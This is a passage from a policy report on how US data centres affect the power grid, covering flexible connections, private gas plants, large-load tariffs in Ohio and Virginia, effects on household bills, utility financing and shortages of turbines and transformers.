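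In late 2025, Camus Energy, the modelling company encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab addressed part of the transmission problem by modelling 500 MW data centres and the local network at six sites in PJM. With a flexible connection and their own capacity, the data centres could open three to five years sooner, and the grid could supply them in more than 99% of hours. Camus sells software for managing such connections, so it has an interest in the result. Because the modelled data centres also brought new capacity, the finding supports building capacity as much as it supports flexible connections.

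Trials have shown that AI servers can cut their power without stopping all their work. In May 2025 Emerald AI, a software company, reduced the power of 256 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix by 25% for three hours while keeping jobs within agreed performance limits. The software slowed or paused work that could wait, such as some training, and protected urgent tasks. The chips drew well under a megawatt, so the trial is weak evidence of how a 500 MW site would respond to repeated requests to cut power during a heatwave.

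Google has tried the method in normal operations. It reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024 under an arrangement with the public utility in Omaha. In 2025 it signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Google controls its buildings and much of the computing inside them. A developer that rents halls to other companies can't pause its tenants' work unless their leases allow it, so it will more often rely on batteries or diesel generators. Air-quality permits may limit how long the generators can run.

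The limited supply of demand response in PJM's July auction suggests that few customers will agree to reduce their demand for the ordinary payment. An earlier connection is worth much more to a data centre. Utilities would therefore get more flexibility by requiring it as a condition of early connection than by paying for it once the data centre has firm service.

### Data centres with their own power plants

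Early in 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned US data centres that would generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 56 GW. That was roughly 30% of all planned data-centre capacity, and twice what the country's existing data centres drew on average in 2025. Most of the generating equipment Cleanview identified would burn natural gas.

Far less private generating capacity is running than is planned, although nobody has a good total. The main federal survey of power plants leaves out those that aren't connected to the grid. The known examples mostly range from tens to hundreds of megawatts. In 2025 campaigners photographed 35 gas turbines, totalling about 420 MW, at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The pipeline company Williams has been building two gas plants, totalling 400 MW, for Meta in New Albany, Ohio. Many of the larger plans still lack turbines, permits or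 finance, and some developers may have announced a private plant mainly to reassure tenants.

Developers choose on-site generation mainly because it is quicker. Engines, small turbines and fuel cells are easier to get than the large turbines utilities want, and developers who use them can avoid the queue for a grid connection. A private plant also protects developers from disputes about future grid charges.

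A data centre that runs without the grid needs spare generators. A 500 MW data centre that relied on 100 MW generators might need seven, or 700 MW in total, so that it could keep running with one under repair and another broken. PJM would need about 600 MW of gas plants to serve the same data centre, because it shares its reserves among millions of customers. Small generators also usually burn more fuel for each unit of electricity.

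Some sites keep a grid connection and use their own plant to reduce what they pay. Under PJM's older rules, a customer could subtract all its on-site generation from the demand on which it paid transmission charges. A 500 MW data centre with a 400 MW plant would pay for 100 MW, even though it might need all 500 MW from the grid if the plant failed. FERC has now accepted a 50 MW limit on how much demand customers can subtract at one location, according to the National Law Review. A large site must therefore buy enough transmission service or accept that it can't always draw on the grid.

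Bank of America estimates that electricity demand will exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. If so, many data centres will have to bring their own supply, accept interruptions or wait. But the estimate relies on utilities' forecasts, which Grid Strategies found to be higher than market analysts'. Independent companies could also fill part of the gap. The 98 GW of spare capacity in the Duke estimate would in theory cover almost all of it, but that capacity may not be where developers want to build.

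On-site generation is the clearest evidence against the hope that demand from AI will renew the grid. The companies most willing to pay for power quickly are investing in equipment that other customers may never use. They also compete with utilities for gas supplies, engineers and some of the same turbines. The 56 GW figure overstates this evidence, because most of the plants don't exist yet and some of the data centres would never have secured a grid connection in time.

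### Does flexibility avoid waste or delay useful investment?

FERC and many companies that commented on the Energy Department's request argue that flexible loads can avoid inefficient and costly network upgrades. In the three-line city, a fourth line built just for the data centre would be needed for only a few hours a year. If the line cost $200 million, each year of delay would save about $15 million in returns to investors.

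But the line would also leave 700 MW spare for other customers, and ordinary growth would require an upgrade in four years anyway. If planners are confident of that growth, interruptible service saves about $60 million and gives them time to choose a better project. If they keep extending the service while the city grows, the data centre's supply will be cut more often, and new factories or housing may have to wait.

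Flexibility therefore avoids waste when a shortage lasts a few hours and few other customers would use the extra equipment. It is a poor substitute for building when a region needs more energy throughout the year, or when a line would benefit several towns. In those cases, SPP's seven-year limit works better than permanent interruptible service, provided that somebody commits to the upgrade at the start. Utilities, however, are biased towards building, since a new line adds to their profit. A commission can guard against building too little or too much by asking for the cost of the line with and without a flexible data centre before it approves either option.

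Private plants don't necessarily connect to the grid later, though developers often describe them as a bridge until the grid is ready. After the Memphis utility connected a 150 MW substation for xAI in 2025, the city's chamber of commerce announced that the company would remove about half its turbines. The owner of rented turbines can move them to another site, which leaves Memphis with no new generation from them.

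A permanent private plant has a better chance of eventually supplying other customers, especially if it is large, efficient and close to a strong transmission line. Its owner would still have to apply for a connection, pay for any upgrades and show that the plant could earn money in the market. Even SPP's nearby plants, which are already connected to the grid, are permitted to serve only their data centre and would need broader rights to sell to others. A state that wants private plants to become shared ones can require developers to install grid-compatible equipment and apply for full connection rights before construction begins. The plants could then supply other customers during a shortage or after the data centre closed.

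## Deciding who pays

A data centre that connects to the grid shares power plants and lines with other customers, so regulators have to decide how much of the cost its owner pays. If the owner pays too little, households subsidise the data centre and may oppose new lines. If the owner pays more than the data centre costs to serve, the surplus can help renew the grid, but if the charge is too high, the owner will build its own power plant instead.

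### How regulators divide the cost

After setting a utility's revenue requirement, a state commission divides it among classes of customer, such as households, small businesses and heavy industry. Each class's share usually depends on how much it uses the system, and the way use is measured makes a large difference for data centres. Suppose data centres account for 2 GW of a utility's 10 GW peak, and their average demand is 82% of their peak, compared with 60% for the whole system. They then make up 20% of peak demand but 27% of energy use. Of $1 billion in yearly plant costs, they would pay $200 million if the commission allocated costs by peak demand and $273 million if it allocated them by energy use.

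Utilities generally pool the cost of shared transmission lines. PJM divides the cost of its largest lines among areas, half by their peak demand and half by how much it expects each to use the line. Customers in other states can therefore pay for part of a line that mainly serves data centres in Virginia. Each local utility passes its share on to its customers. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld one such charge, which appears on all AEP Ohio customers' bills, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*.

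Suppose a network costs $500 million a year and serves a peak of 10 GW, so customers pay $50,000 a year for each megawatt. A 1 GW data centre then joins and pays the same rate.

| Yearly cost of upgrades | New price per MW | Data centre pays | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | about $48,200 | $48 million | save $18 million |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $50 million | no change |
| $100 million | about $54,500 | $55 million | pay $45 million more |

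A commission can look for such subsidies by calculating a utility's return from each customer class. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) reports that Dominion earned 3.01% on the transmission assets serving its largest, steadiest customers, mostly data centres, and 22.41% on those serving the other customers in their old class. Dominion's average allowed return is about 7.5%, so the data centres paid roughly $45 million a year too little for each $1 billion of transmission assets. This is only a rough guide, because Dominion uses a different method to set its actual transmission charges.

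When data centres push up the price in PJM's capacity auction, every supplier that buys capacity there pays more, including suppliers in states with few data centres. A state could not prevent this by charging data centres for all the wires they need.

Other customers also pay if a data centre leaves before covering the cost of what the utility built for it. Regulators use large-load tariffs mainly to reduce that risk.

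### What a large-load tariff requires

A large-load tariff requires a customer to commit money before the utility builds. The contract sets how many years the customer must pay and a minimum payment, which is a share of the capacity it has reserved. If the minimum is 85%, a data centre that reserved 500 MW pays for at least 425 MW, even if it draws only 200 MW. A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee. The customer also provides collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, which the utility can claim if the customer can't pay.

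AEP Ohio, the main utility around Columbus, and Dominion have chosen different terms for data centres. *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*, by the law firm Vorys, gives most of AEP Ohio's terms. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* adds the size of the collateral.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
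|---|---|---|
| Customers | New data centres and expansions above 25 MW | Any customer of at least 25 MW with a load factor of at least 75% |
| Contract length | Up to four years to reach full demand, then at least eight more | 14 years, including up to four to reach full demand |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges; no exit until five years after reaching full demand | All the minimum charges left in the contract |
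| Collateral | Half of the minimum charges, unless the customer has strong credit and ample cash | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for strong credit |
| Start | Summer 2025 | January 2027 |

Dominion requires $750 million in collateral for a 500 MW data centre, or $225 million with the largest discount. It returns a fourteenth of the collateral each year.

A minimum payment sets the least capacity a customer must pay for, but the price of that capacity can still be too low to cover the cost of the upgrades. In the pooled example, the data centre that needed $100 million of upgrades a year would pay $55 million if it used all the capacity it had reserved, and about $46 million at the 85% minimum. Other customers would pay the rest in either case.

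### When the asset outlasts the contract

Contracts of 12 to 15 years are also short compared with the life of the equipment. Customers repay the $1 billion line from the earlier examples over 40 years, so $625 million is still unpaid at the end of a 15-year contract. If the data centre left then and nobody replaced it, other customers would pay about $72 million in the next year and about $1.23 billion over the remaining 25 years, including the return.

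The data centre might also leave after ten years. The table applies the two utilities' exit fees to the same 15-year contract, assuming that the data centre's charges had exactly covered the asset's yearly cost.

| What the data centre does | Unpaid when it leaves | Exit fee | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays 15 years | $625 million | none | $625 million |
| Leaves after 10 and pays the last five years' minimum charges (Dominion's rule) | $750 million | $329 million | $421 million |
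| Leaves after 10 and pays three years' minimum charges (AEP Ohio's rule) | $750 million | $202 million | $548 million |
| Goes bankrupt after 10, with no collateral | $750 million | none | $750 million |

Dominion's rule looks better for other customers than a completed contract, but it makes them take over the debt five years sooner. At a 7.5% return, $421 million after ten years is equivalent to about $604 million after 15. The fee therefore does little more than hold the customer to its contract, and neither tariff recovers what is still unpaid when the contract ends.

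Other customers would have to take over at most $625 million after a completed contract, and less if new customers use the asset and share its cost.

A commission that wants to remove the risk can make the data centre repay the whole asset within 15 years, at a higher yearly charge. This would do the most for the grid of any terms. If the data centre left after that, other customers would have equipment with 25 years of life left and pay only for its upkeep. But the higher charge might lead the company to choose a state with easier terms.

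### AEP Ohio's shrinking queue

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres while it studied how to serve about 30,000 MW of requests. Peak demand from all its Ohio customers had been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). In May 2024 the company asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a tariff only for data centres.

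Two groups then filed rival settlements. The commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed AEP Ohio's (PUCO, 2025). Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a group of Ohio manufacturers backed the other, which would have set terms for large customers in every industry. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that this second settlement would have moved more of the cost onto households. PUCO approved AEP Ohio's version in July 2025. According to EPRI, it found that data centres pose "a different type of risk" from other customers, and a larger one.

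The tariff gave developers in the queue 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of roughly $10,000–100,000. They also had to own their site or hold exclusive rights to it. After the study, they had 60 days to sign a contract and agree to repay all construction costs if they cancelled or delayed by more than a year.

| Stage | Demand |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | about 30,000 MW |
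| Developers that requested a study (36 sites) | 13,023 MW |
| Developers that signed under the tariff | 5,642 MW |
| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12,219 MW |
| All signed contracts | 17,861 MW |

More than half of the requested demand disappeared before anyone had to sign a long contract. A fee of $100,000 is small for a real project, so the requirement to control a site probably removed more requests than the fee did. Some developers may also have given up during the two-year wait or gone to another state. The tariff may not have caused the whole drop, but AEP Ohio learned from it which customers would commit.

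Forecasters can misuse the tariff's terms. In a September 2025 presentation to PJM, AEP (2025) multiplied the 13.0 GW in the study stage by 85% and added the result, 11.1 GW, to its long-term forecast. But 85% is the share of capacity a customer must pay for, which may be more than it draws. By February 2026 customers had signed for only 5.6 GW, and the same calculation would have given 4.8 GW. New Project Media reports that AEP Ohio now intends to use the lower figure for transmission planning. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects that the company never used the original 30 GW as a planning forecast, so dropping it saved customers nothing.

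The tariff's largest gap is the 12,219 MW of demand contracted earlier, which is more than two-thirds of the contracted total. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, existing customers and those already under contract are currently exempt, though a pending rate case could change this. The tariff also offers no protection against higher capacity prices, because AEP Ohio delivers electricity rather than selling power from its own plants.

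Manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility shouldn't single out one industry. Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff in March 2026. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites the group's own expert witness, who said minimum payments could create "several billion dollars in new costs". PUCO was not persuaded, but the concern has some basis because signed contracts help AEP justify adding to its rate base, and all customers share any costs it pools.

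### Virginia's new rate class

Virginia's commission created Dominion's new rate class, GS-5, in November 2025. Its minimum payment for wires will also apply to most existing data centres, except those that Dominion served before 2016. The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers that sign from January 2027, which gives developers a reason to sign before then.

In the same order, the commission refused to let Dominion base its 2026–2027 rates on all the data-centre investment it had forecast. The commission accepted only projects with signed service agreements or with construction agreements that were signed or nearly signed. Dominion can recover further spending later if more customers arrive, so the decision mainly protects households from paying early for projects that fail.

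The minimum generation charge excludes what Dominion pays for capacity in PJM's auctions. A state senate bill would have required Dominion to propose charging the whole net cost of those purchases to the GS-5 class, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026).

On 31 July 2026 the commission ordered Dominion to draft a policy under which new and expanding large customers would pay upfront for "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that link them to the main transmission network. According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, the payment would be the cost of the facilities minus the transmission charges Dominion expected the customer to pay. If the facilities cost $80 million and Dominion expected $50 million in charges, the customer would pay $30 million upfront. If Dominion expected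 $80 million or more, the customer would pay nothing upfront. The number of years of charges Dominion counts will matter a great deal, because money counted towards the customer's own facilities can't also help pay for the shared network.

An upfront payment is the most reliable protection against stranded costs, because the utility already has the money if the customer leaves. It also gives Dominion less reason to overbuild, since a utility normally earns no return on equipment that a customer has paid for.

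The commission left open who should pay for upgrades deeper in the network. States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) reports that a future case could assign the 115-mile, 765 kV Valley Link line directly to the GS-5 class. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026) points out that the order doesn't cover new power plants, capacity prices or lines the commission has already approved. Dominion's draft was due by the end of October, and the commission must hold another case before the policy takes effect.

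A separate part of the order changed how Dominion divides about $1.5 billion of transmission costs. It cut the monthly increase for a typical household from $2.90 to $0.94 by counting forecast growth in large loads and the new minimum payments. Governor Abigail Spanberger said the order would save Virginians "hundreds of millions of dollars" and make data centres pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require. Her office published no calculation of the savings. If Dominion has about 2.5 million households, the lower increase saves them roughly $60 million a year, so saving hundreds of millions would take several years or depend on the policy still to come. The claim that data centres will pay the full cost is wrong for now, because nobody has settled who pays for the shared upgrades.

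### What has happened to bills

Between 2019 and 2024, real electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association's account of a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. The study covers all growth in demand, not only growth from data centres. It can't show that growth lowered prices, because cheap power also attracts large customers and some states had costs unrelated to demand. In California, for example, prices rose by nearly 40% in 2021–2024, largely because of wildfires.

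Watten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data centres on electricity prices by using the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables often follow highways, so the plans influenced where companies built data centres, and the researchers assumed that they did not otherwise affect electricity prices. After allowing for population and economic output, they found that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%. They calculate that the growth in data centres reduced the average household's price by 6% between 2019 and 2024, or roughly one cent per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

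They also found little sign that households had subsidised other customers. When commercial and industrial sales in a state rose by 10%, household electricity prices fell by about 1%, though this is only a correlation.

The highway method has weaknesses. Highways may have affected electricity prices through factories and suburbs in ways that population and output don't capture. They are also only a moderately good predictor of where data centres are built. A test designed for that second problem still rules out a price increase. Two of the three economists work for EPRI, the power industry's research body, but their result fits the Berkeley comparison.

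PJM's market monitor reaches a very different result for capacity costs. It reruns the auctions without data centres and attributes almost $8 billion a year of recent charges to them. That is about 0.9 cents for each of the roughly 850 billion kWh that PJM's customers use annually, although customers with their own plants or long contracts pay less.

For Texas, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* estimates the effect of 371 announced projects in 2030. It finds that they would add 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs between May and October, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase and transmission charges the rest. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Building gas plants beside the data centres would cut the 1.64-cent increase to 0.92 cents.

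Many of those projects will never open, but the effect doesn't shrink in proportion. If only a quarter of the announced demand appeared, wholesale prices would still add 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all of it did. The division of shared transmission costs matters less. If data centres paid none of them, the total increase would rise from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. Texas divides these costs according to customers' demand at the summer peaks, so a data centre that switches off during those peaks can avoid most of its share.

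### Why the studies disagree

The studies cover different periods. Watten and colleagues' data ends in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Until then, many utilities had spare capacity, and new customers helped to pay for it. Average US bills rose in 2025 at more than 2.5 times the rate of inflation, according to S&P Global Ratings figures in Hale's report, though data centres were one of several causes. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* argues that rising demand is now accelerating older pressures, including storm and wildfire costs.

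The two estimates also treat supply differently. Watten and colleagues' estimate includes the plants that utilities can build over a decade in response to new demand. The market monitor's calculation includes only the plants already available. This is reasonable for a single auction. Over a longer period it would overstate the effect if developers could build new plants, but at present they mostly can't build them in time.

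A comparison between states can also miss costs that cross borders. If data centres in Virginia raise capacity prices in both Virginia and New Jersey, Virginia doesn't look expensive by comparison. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states and found a small increase that was not statistically significant, but their method was weak at detecting such effects.

Meeks, Pless and colleagues found that utilities invested more after data centres arrived, but prices could still fall because the utilities also sold more electricity. The evidence as a whole suggests that data centres lowered prices modestly in most of the country until 2024 and have raised them in PJM since mid-2025. Each effect is around one cent per kWh. Regulators therefore can't rely on the earlier record to predict prices where supply is short.

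### Who wants data centres to pay

Hale reports that Julien Dumoulin-Smith, a Jefferies analyst, called charging data centres the closest thing to a "silver bullet" because of their "willingness to absorb disproportionate costs". He thinks developers know that they are losing public support and can afford higher prices better than anyone else. Developers have been less willing before regulators. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed AEP Ohio's settlement. In Virginia, Amazon opposed mandatory charges for transmission, while Google supported voluntary payments. Yet developers signed up for 5,642 MW in Ohio on the strict terms, which is better evidence of what they will accept than their speeches or legal filings.

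The law also limits how much data centres can be charged above their own costs. Regulators must generally tie a customer's price to the cost of serving it and avoid undue discrimination. Virginia's commission said it wanted a "fair and reasonable — but not excessive" allocation of costs, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. A commission that charged data centres for replacing old poles in a distant town would risk a lawsuit. Voluntary payments, or a surplus from ordinary prices, are safer ways to fund such work.

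In a complaint reported by Howland, consumer advocates from five states ask FERC to decide who pays for network upgrades. FERC's June orders address cost shifts between companies that buy transmission service, but leave shifts between retail customers to the states. Maryland's utility commission can protect households from the costs of data centres in Maryland, but it can't charge data centres in Virginia.

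Some utilities want FERC to act too. *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* (Howland, 2026) describes a proposal from FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, to follow FERC's general policy for gas pipelines, under which existing customers shouldn't subsidise an expansion for new ones. In the pooled example, the data centre would pay the full $100 million for its upgrades, and other customers' charges would stay the same. This rule would be harder to apply to a line that serves several data centres and a growing city, because regulators would first have to decide who caused the need for the line.

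### Which pledges bind

In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Microsoft had already promised in January to ask for rates high enough to cover its costs. A state commission can't enforce such promises unless their terms appear in a contract, tariff, order or law.

| Commitment | What can enforce it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledge by seven companies | Nothing at a state commission until its terms enter a contract, tariff, order or law | Sets no utility's prices |
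| Microsoft's promise to pay its way | The same | Regulators must still approve the rates |
| Meta's contract for Entergy's first three plants | The contract | Ends after 15 years |
| Georgia Power's guarantee to customers | An agreement that the state commission approved | Covers 2029–2031 |
| AEP Ohio's tariff | A PUCO order and signed contracts | Exempts 12,219 MW of earlier contracts |
| Dominion's GS-5 class | A Virginia commission order, from 2027 | Leaves out capacity costs and, so far, shared upgrades |

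Public promises can still be useful in a rate case. A commission can write Microsoft's promises into a tariff and ask the company to support it, and Microsoft would find it awkward to refuse.

A company that pays every charge on its own bill can still make electricity more expensive for others. If its demand raises PJM's capacity price, other customers pay most of the increase, and no tariff for power lines recovers that money. The company can offset the increase only by bringing new supply or using less electricity when the grid is short of power.

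## Raising the money and finding equipment, workers and local consent

When a technology company agrees to pay for a power plant over 15 years, the utility must still raise most of the money at the start, because builders and manufacturers want to be paid as the work goes on. The utility also needs turbines, transformers and electricians, and the data centre needs local consent to open. A lack of any of these can delay a project that regulators have already approved.

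### How a utility pays for a large plan

Suppose a utility has a rate base of $20 billion, half from shareholders and half from lenders. At the average allowed return of 9.73% on the shareholders' half, it makes a profit of $973 million a year and pays out about $620 million of that as dividends. It keeps the other $350 million or so and collects $500 million in depreciation, which leaves about $850 million to invest. If it wants to spend $3 billion in a year, it has to raise another $2.15 billion.

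Debt is usually the cheapest source of money, but a utility must pay the interest even if its projects do badly. Issuing new shares raises money that the utility doesn't have to repay, but it dilutes the existing shares. A utility can also sell part of a subsidiary, as AEP did in 2025, when two investment firms paid $2.82 billion for 19.9% of two of its transmission businesses. *Energy Transmission Emerges as Bottleneck for Digital Infrastructure*, from Chief Investment Officer, reports that pension funds and other large investors have become more willing to lend privately to infrastructure projects with long contracts.

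A data centre can reduce the sum a utility has to raise by paying upfront. Collateral such as a bank's letter of credit does not reduce that sum, because it protects the utility if the customer fails but provides no cash for construction.

Credit ratings limit how much a utility can borrow cheaply. Rating agencies compare its debt with its funds from operations, roughly the cash left each year after running costs, interest and taxes. In the example, these funds are $1.47 billion, or 14.7% of the $10 billion debt. If the utility borrowed the whole $2.15 billion, the ratio would fall to 12.1% before customers started paying for the new assets.

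The minimum varies by company. In *Entegrus Powerlines Inc Outlook Revised To Stable From Negative*, S&P expects the small Canadian utility's ratio to be above 13%. With that limit, the utility in the example could borrow about $1.33 billion and would need $820 million from new shares or customers' upfront payments. If it sold shares, the ratio would return to about 14.7% once its rates included the new assets. A quick decision by the regulator therefore matters a lot to lenders, and S&P improved Entegrus's outlook because Ontario's regulator had dealt with such delays.

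A downgrade would raise the utility's interest costs. An extra half percentage point on $11.33 billion of debt would cost about $57 million a year once the utility had refinanced all of it, and customers would probably pay most of that.

City-owned utilities and cooperatives cannot raise money by selling shares. S&P's *U.S. Public Power And Electric Cooperative 2026 Outlook* (2025) was negative, because these utilities need expensive new infrastructure while their customers are less able to afford higher rates.

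### Why Fitch and S&P disagreed in 2026

In May 2026 S&P, one of the main rating agencies, raised its outlook for North American utilities from "negative" to "stable". In June Fitch, another main agency, lowered its own from "neutral" to "deteriorating".

S&P had turned negative on regulated utilities in February 2024. Grosberg, in *Regulated Utilities*, explained that many companies already had negative outlooks and little room before a downgrade. Hale reports that S&P now expects at least two years of stability, after six years in which downgrades mostly outnumbered upgrades. S&P still lists heavy spending, data-centre growth and customers' bills as risks.

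Fitch was more worried about whether regulators would let utilities recover their spending. According to Utility Dive, Fitch noted that household electricity prices had risen 10.2% in the year to March and that 36 states would elect governors in November. In April the Pennsylvania utility PECO had withdrawn a request for $510 million in higher electricity and gas rates over concerns about affordability. Fitch accepted that data centres could help spread fixed costs, but thought the benefit would come too slowly to offset the near-term pressure on bills.

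The two views are compatible because S&P was mainly judging where ratings were heading, while Fitch was judging business conditions. A utility that faces a tougher regulator can protect its rating by selling more shares or cutting its investment plan. Fitch's concern matters more for the grid, because a utility that cuts its plan is likely to start with work that no large customer is waiting for, such as replacing old local lines. Informed Infrastructure's *2026 North American Utilities Outlook* is neutral. It forecasts that some companies' debt will rise relative to their income, but that they will still be able to borrow.

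### Federal loans

The federal government can lend to utilities at lower interest rates than private investors. In October 2025 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. AEP expected the loan to save customers $275 million over 30 years. In February 2026 the department announced $26.5 billion in loans to Georgia Power and its sister company Alabama Power for gas plants, batteries, transmission lines and upgrades to existing plants.

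These loans make projects cheaper, but they still count as debt, and taxpayers could lose money if the borrower fails. The AEP loan is the better example of grid renewal because it pays for work on existing lines across several states.

The Department of Energy has also looked for ways to support projects that serve data centres directly. Its *Speed to Power* (2025) asked utilities, developers and large customers how the department should use its funding for big power and grid projects. One of the programmes involved is the Transmission Facilitation Program, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *U.S. Department of Energy Requests Public Input* (2025). Under this programme, the government can buy capacity on a planned line and resell it later, so the developer has a customer before any data centre signs up.

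### The wait for turbines, transformers and breakers

Money can't shorten the queue for equipment by much. The table compares recent waits and prices with earlier ones.

| Equipment | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines: wait | About three years at GE Vernova (April 2025) | About five years at GE Vernova (mid-2026) |
| Gas turbines: price | About $200 per kW (2019) | $600 per kW (projected for 2027) |
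| Large transformers: wait | About one year (2021, all power transformers) | Three to five years (June 2026) |
| High-voltage circuit breakers: wait | – | Nearly three years (late 2023) |

Estimates of how much transformer prices have risen differ widely. The Atlantic Council cites utilities that pay four to six times what they paid before 2022. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the price of large transformers had risen 77% since 2019. The higher figure may be right for urgent or unusual orders, but it is probably too high as an average. Breakers, the switches that cut off a faulty line, have fewer published prices.

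GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the market for large gas turbines, had a backlog of about 50 GW in April 2025, counting both firm orders and reservations for factory slots. By mid-2026 the backlog was 116 GW. Firm orders made up 29 GW of the April 2025 total, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025).

Foley, of the research firm Enverus, writes that GE Vernova has sold out until 2031 and that the cost of a new combined-cycle gas plant has more than doubled since 2020. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* gives the turbine prices in the table. BNP Paribas estimates that a complete plant now costs $3,000 per kW. If that is right, the cost has risen by at least $1,500 per kW, of which the turbine accounts for about $400. Lower turbine prices alone would therefore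 not return the cost of a plant to its 2020 level.

Foley estimates that an efficient new gas plant needs a capacity price above $400 per megawatt-day in PJM, where the last auction paid $325, or a contract at about $70 per megawatt-hour in Texas. These costs make existing plants more valuable, and companies are paying more to buy them.

### Whether manufacturers are expanding

Turbine manufacturers are adding capacity, but more slowly than orders have grown. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that GE Vernova produces about 20 GW of turbines a year and plans to reach 24 GW by 2028 and about 30 GW by 2030. On that schedule, the company would need until around the end of 2030 to build what it had on its books in mid-2026. Siemens Energy's backlog grew from about 60 GW in March to 69 GW in June, and one of its executives said slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling up "very quickly", according to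 S&P Global. Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines rose from 23 GW to 35 GW in a year.

The companies have reason to be careful. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), the industry had too much turbine capacity for much of the past decade, and current orders are driven by gas export terminals and grid reliability as well as data centres.

Transformer makers are also building factories. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a factory in Virginia for large transformers, which it plans to open in 2028, and Siemens Energy is building one in North Carolina. GE Vernova has taken full ownership of Prolec GE, a transformer maker with a large order book (GE Vernova (2026)), but the purchase does not in itself increase the supply of transformers.

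New factories for grid equipment are some of the best evidence that the data-centre boom will help the wider grid. Unlike a substation built for Meta, a transformer factory can supply a rural cooperative after the data centres have bought what they need. Until the factories open, data centres and cooperatives compete for the same equipment. The Department of Energy cites an April 2026 presidential finding that American production of grid equipment is limited and that buyers depend on foreign suppliers.

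### The order on foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an order that could make some of that equipment harder to buy. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), covers transformers, breakers, turbines, batteries, inverters, backup generators and control systems, along with their software. It applies to power stations and to transmission lines of 69 kV and above, but not to local distribution.

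The order bans a purchase only if the energy secretary finds that it involves a supplier with ties to a "covered" country and poses an unacceptable risk. The secretary can also approve suppliers in advance, allow purchases with conditions, or order utilities to remove equipment they have already installed. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 covered countries, of which China is the only one that supplies a wide range of power equipment.

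The order's effect will therefore differ by type of equipment. American utilities import most of their large transformers, but mainly from countries such as South Korea and Mexico. According to Utility Dive, China makes at least 80% of the world's lithium-ion battery cells. Martucci (2026) reports in *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* that the research firm BloombergNEF expects the order to delay or cancel some storage projects. Batteries are among the quickest ways to add capacity, and Georgia Power's plan includes more than 3,000 MW of them.

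Manufacturers and utilities support the order's aim but worry about how the government will apply it. T&D World's *Trump blocks some foreign made grid equipment in US citing national emergency* reports that the National Electrical Manufacturers Association backs the order. But the association's head of regulatory affairs told Utility Dive that it could confuse the market, especially over what counts as foreign-designed software. The Edison Electric Institute said it would work with the government to keep electricity reliable and affordable. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that by November companies were warning that rules based on where equipment comes from, rather than what it can do, threatened investment. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* said compliance could make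 projects slower and more expensive.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the extra cost, because the detailed rules are not due until about 24 December (McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026)). Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) points out that the order doesn't promise relief to developers who miss federally controlled deadlines because of the order. A battery developer in PJM's emergency purchase might therefore have to pay a penalty for a delay that the government caused.

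The final rules could be much narrower than the order, judging by a similar one that Trump issued in May 2020. According to the American Public Power Association, the only ban that followed covered certain Chinese equipment at utilities serving critical defence sites, and President Biden revoked it. Meanwhile, a utility that needs a battery in 2027 has to decide whether to buy one without knowing the final rules.

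### Workers

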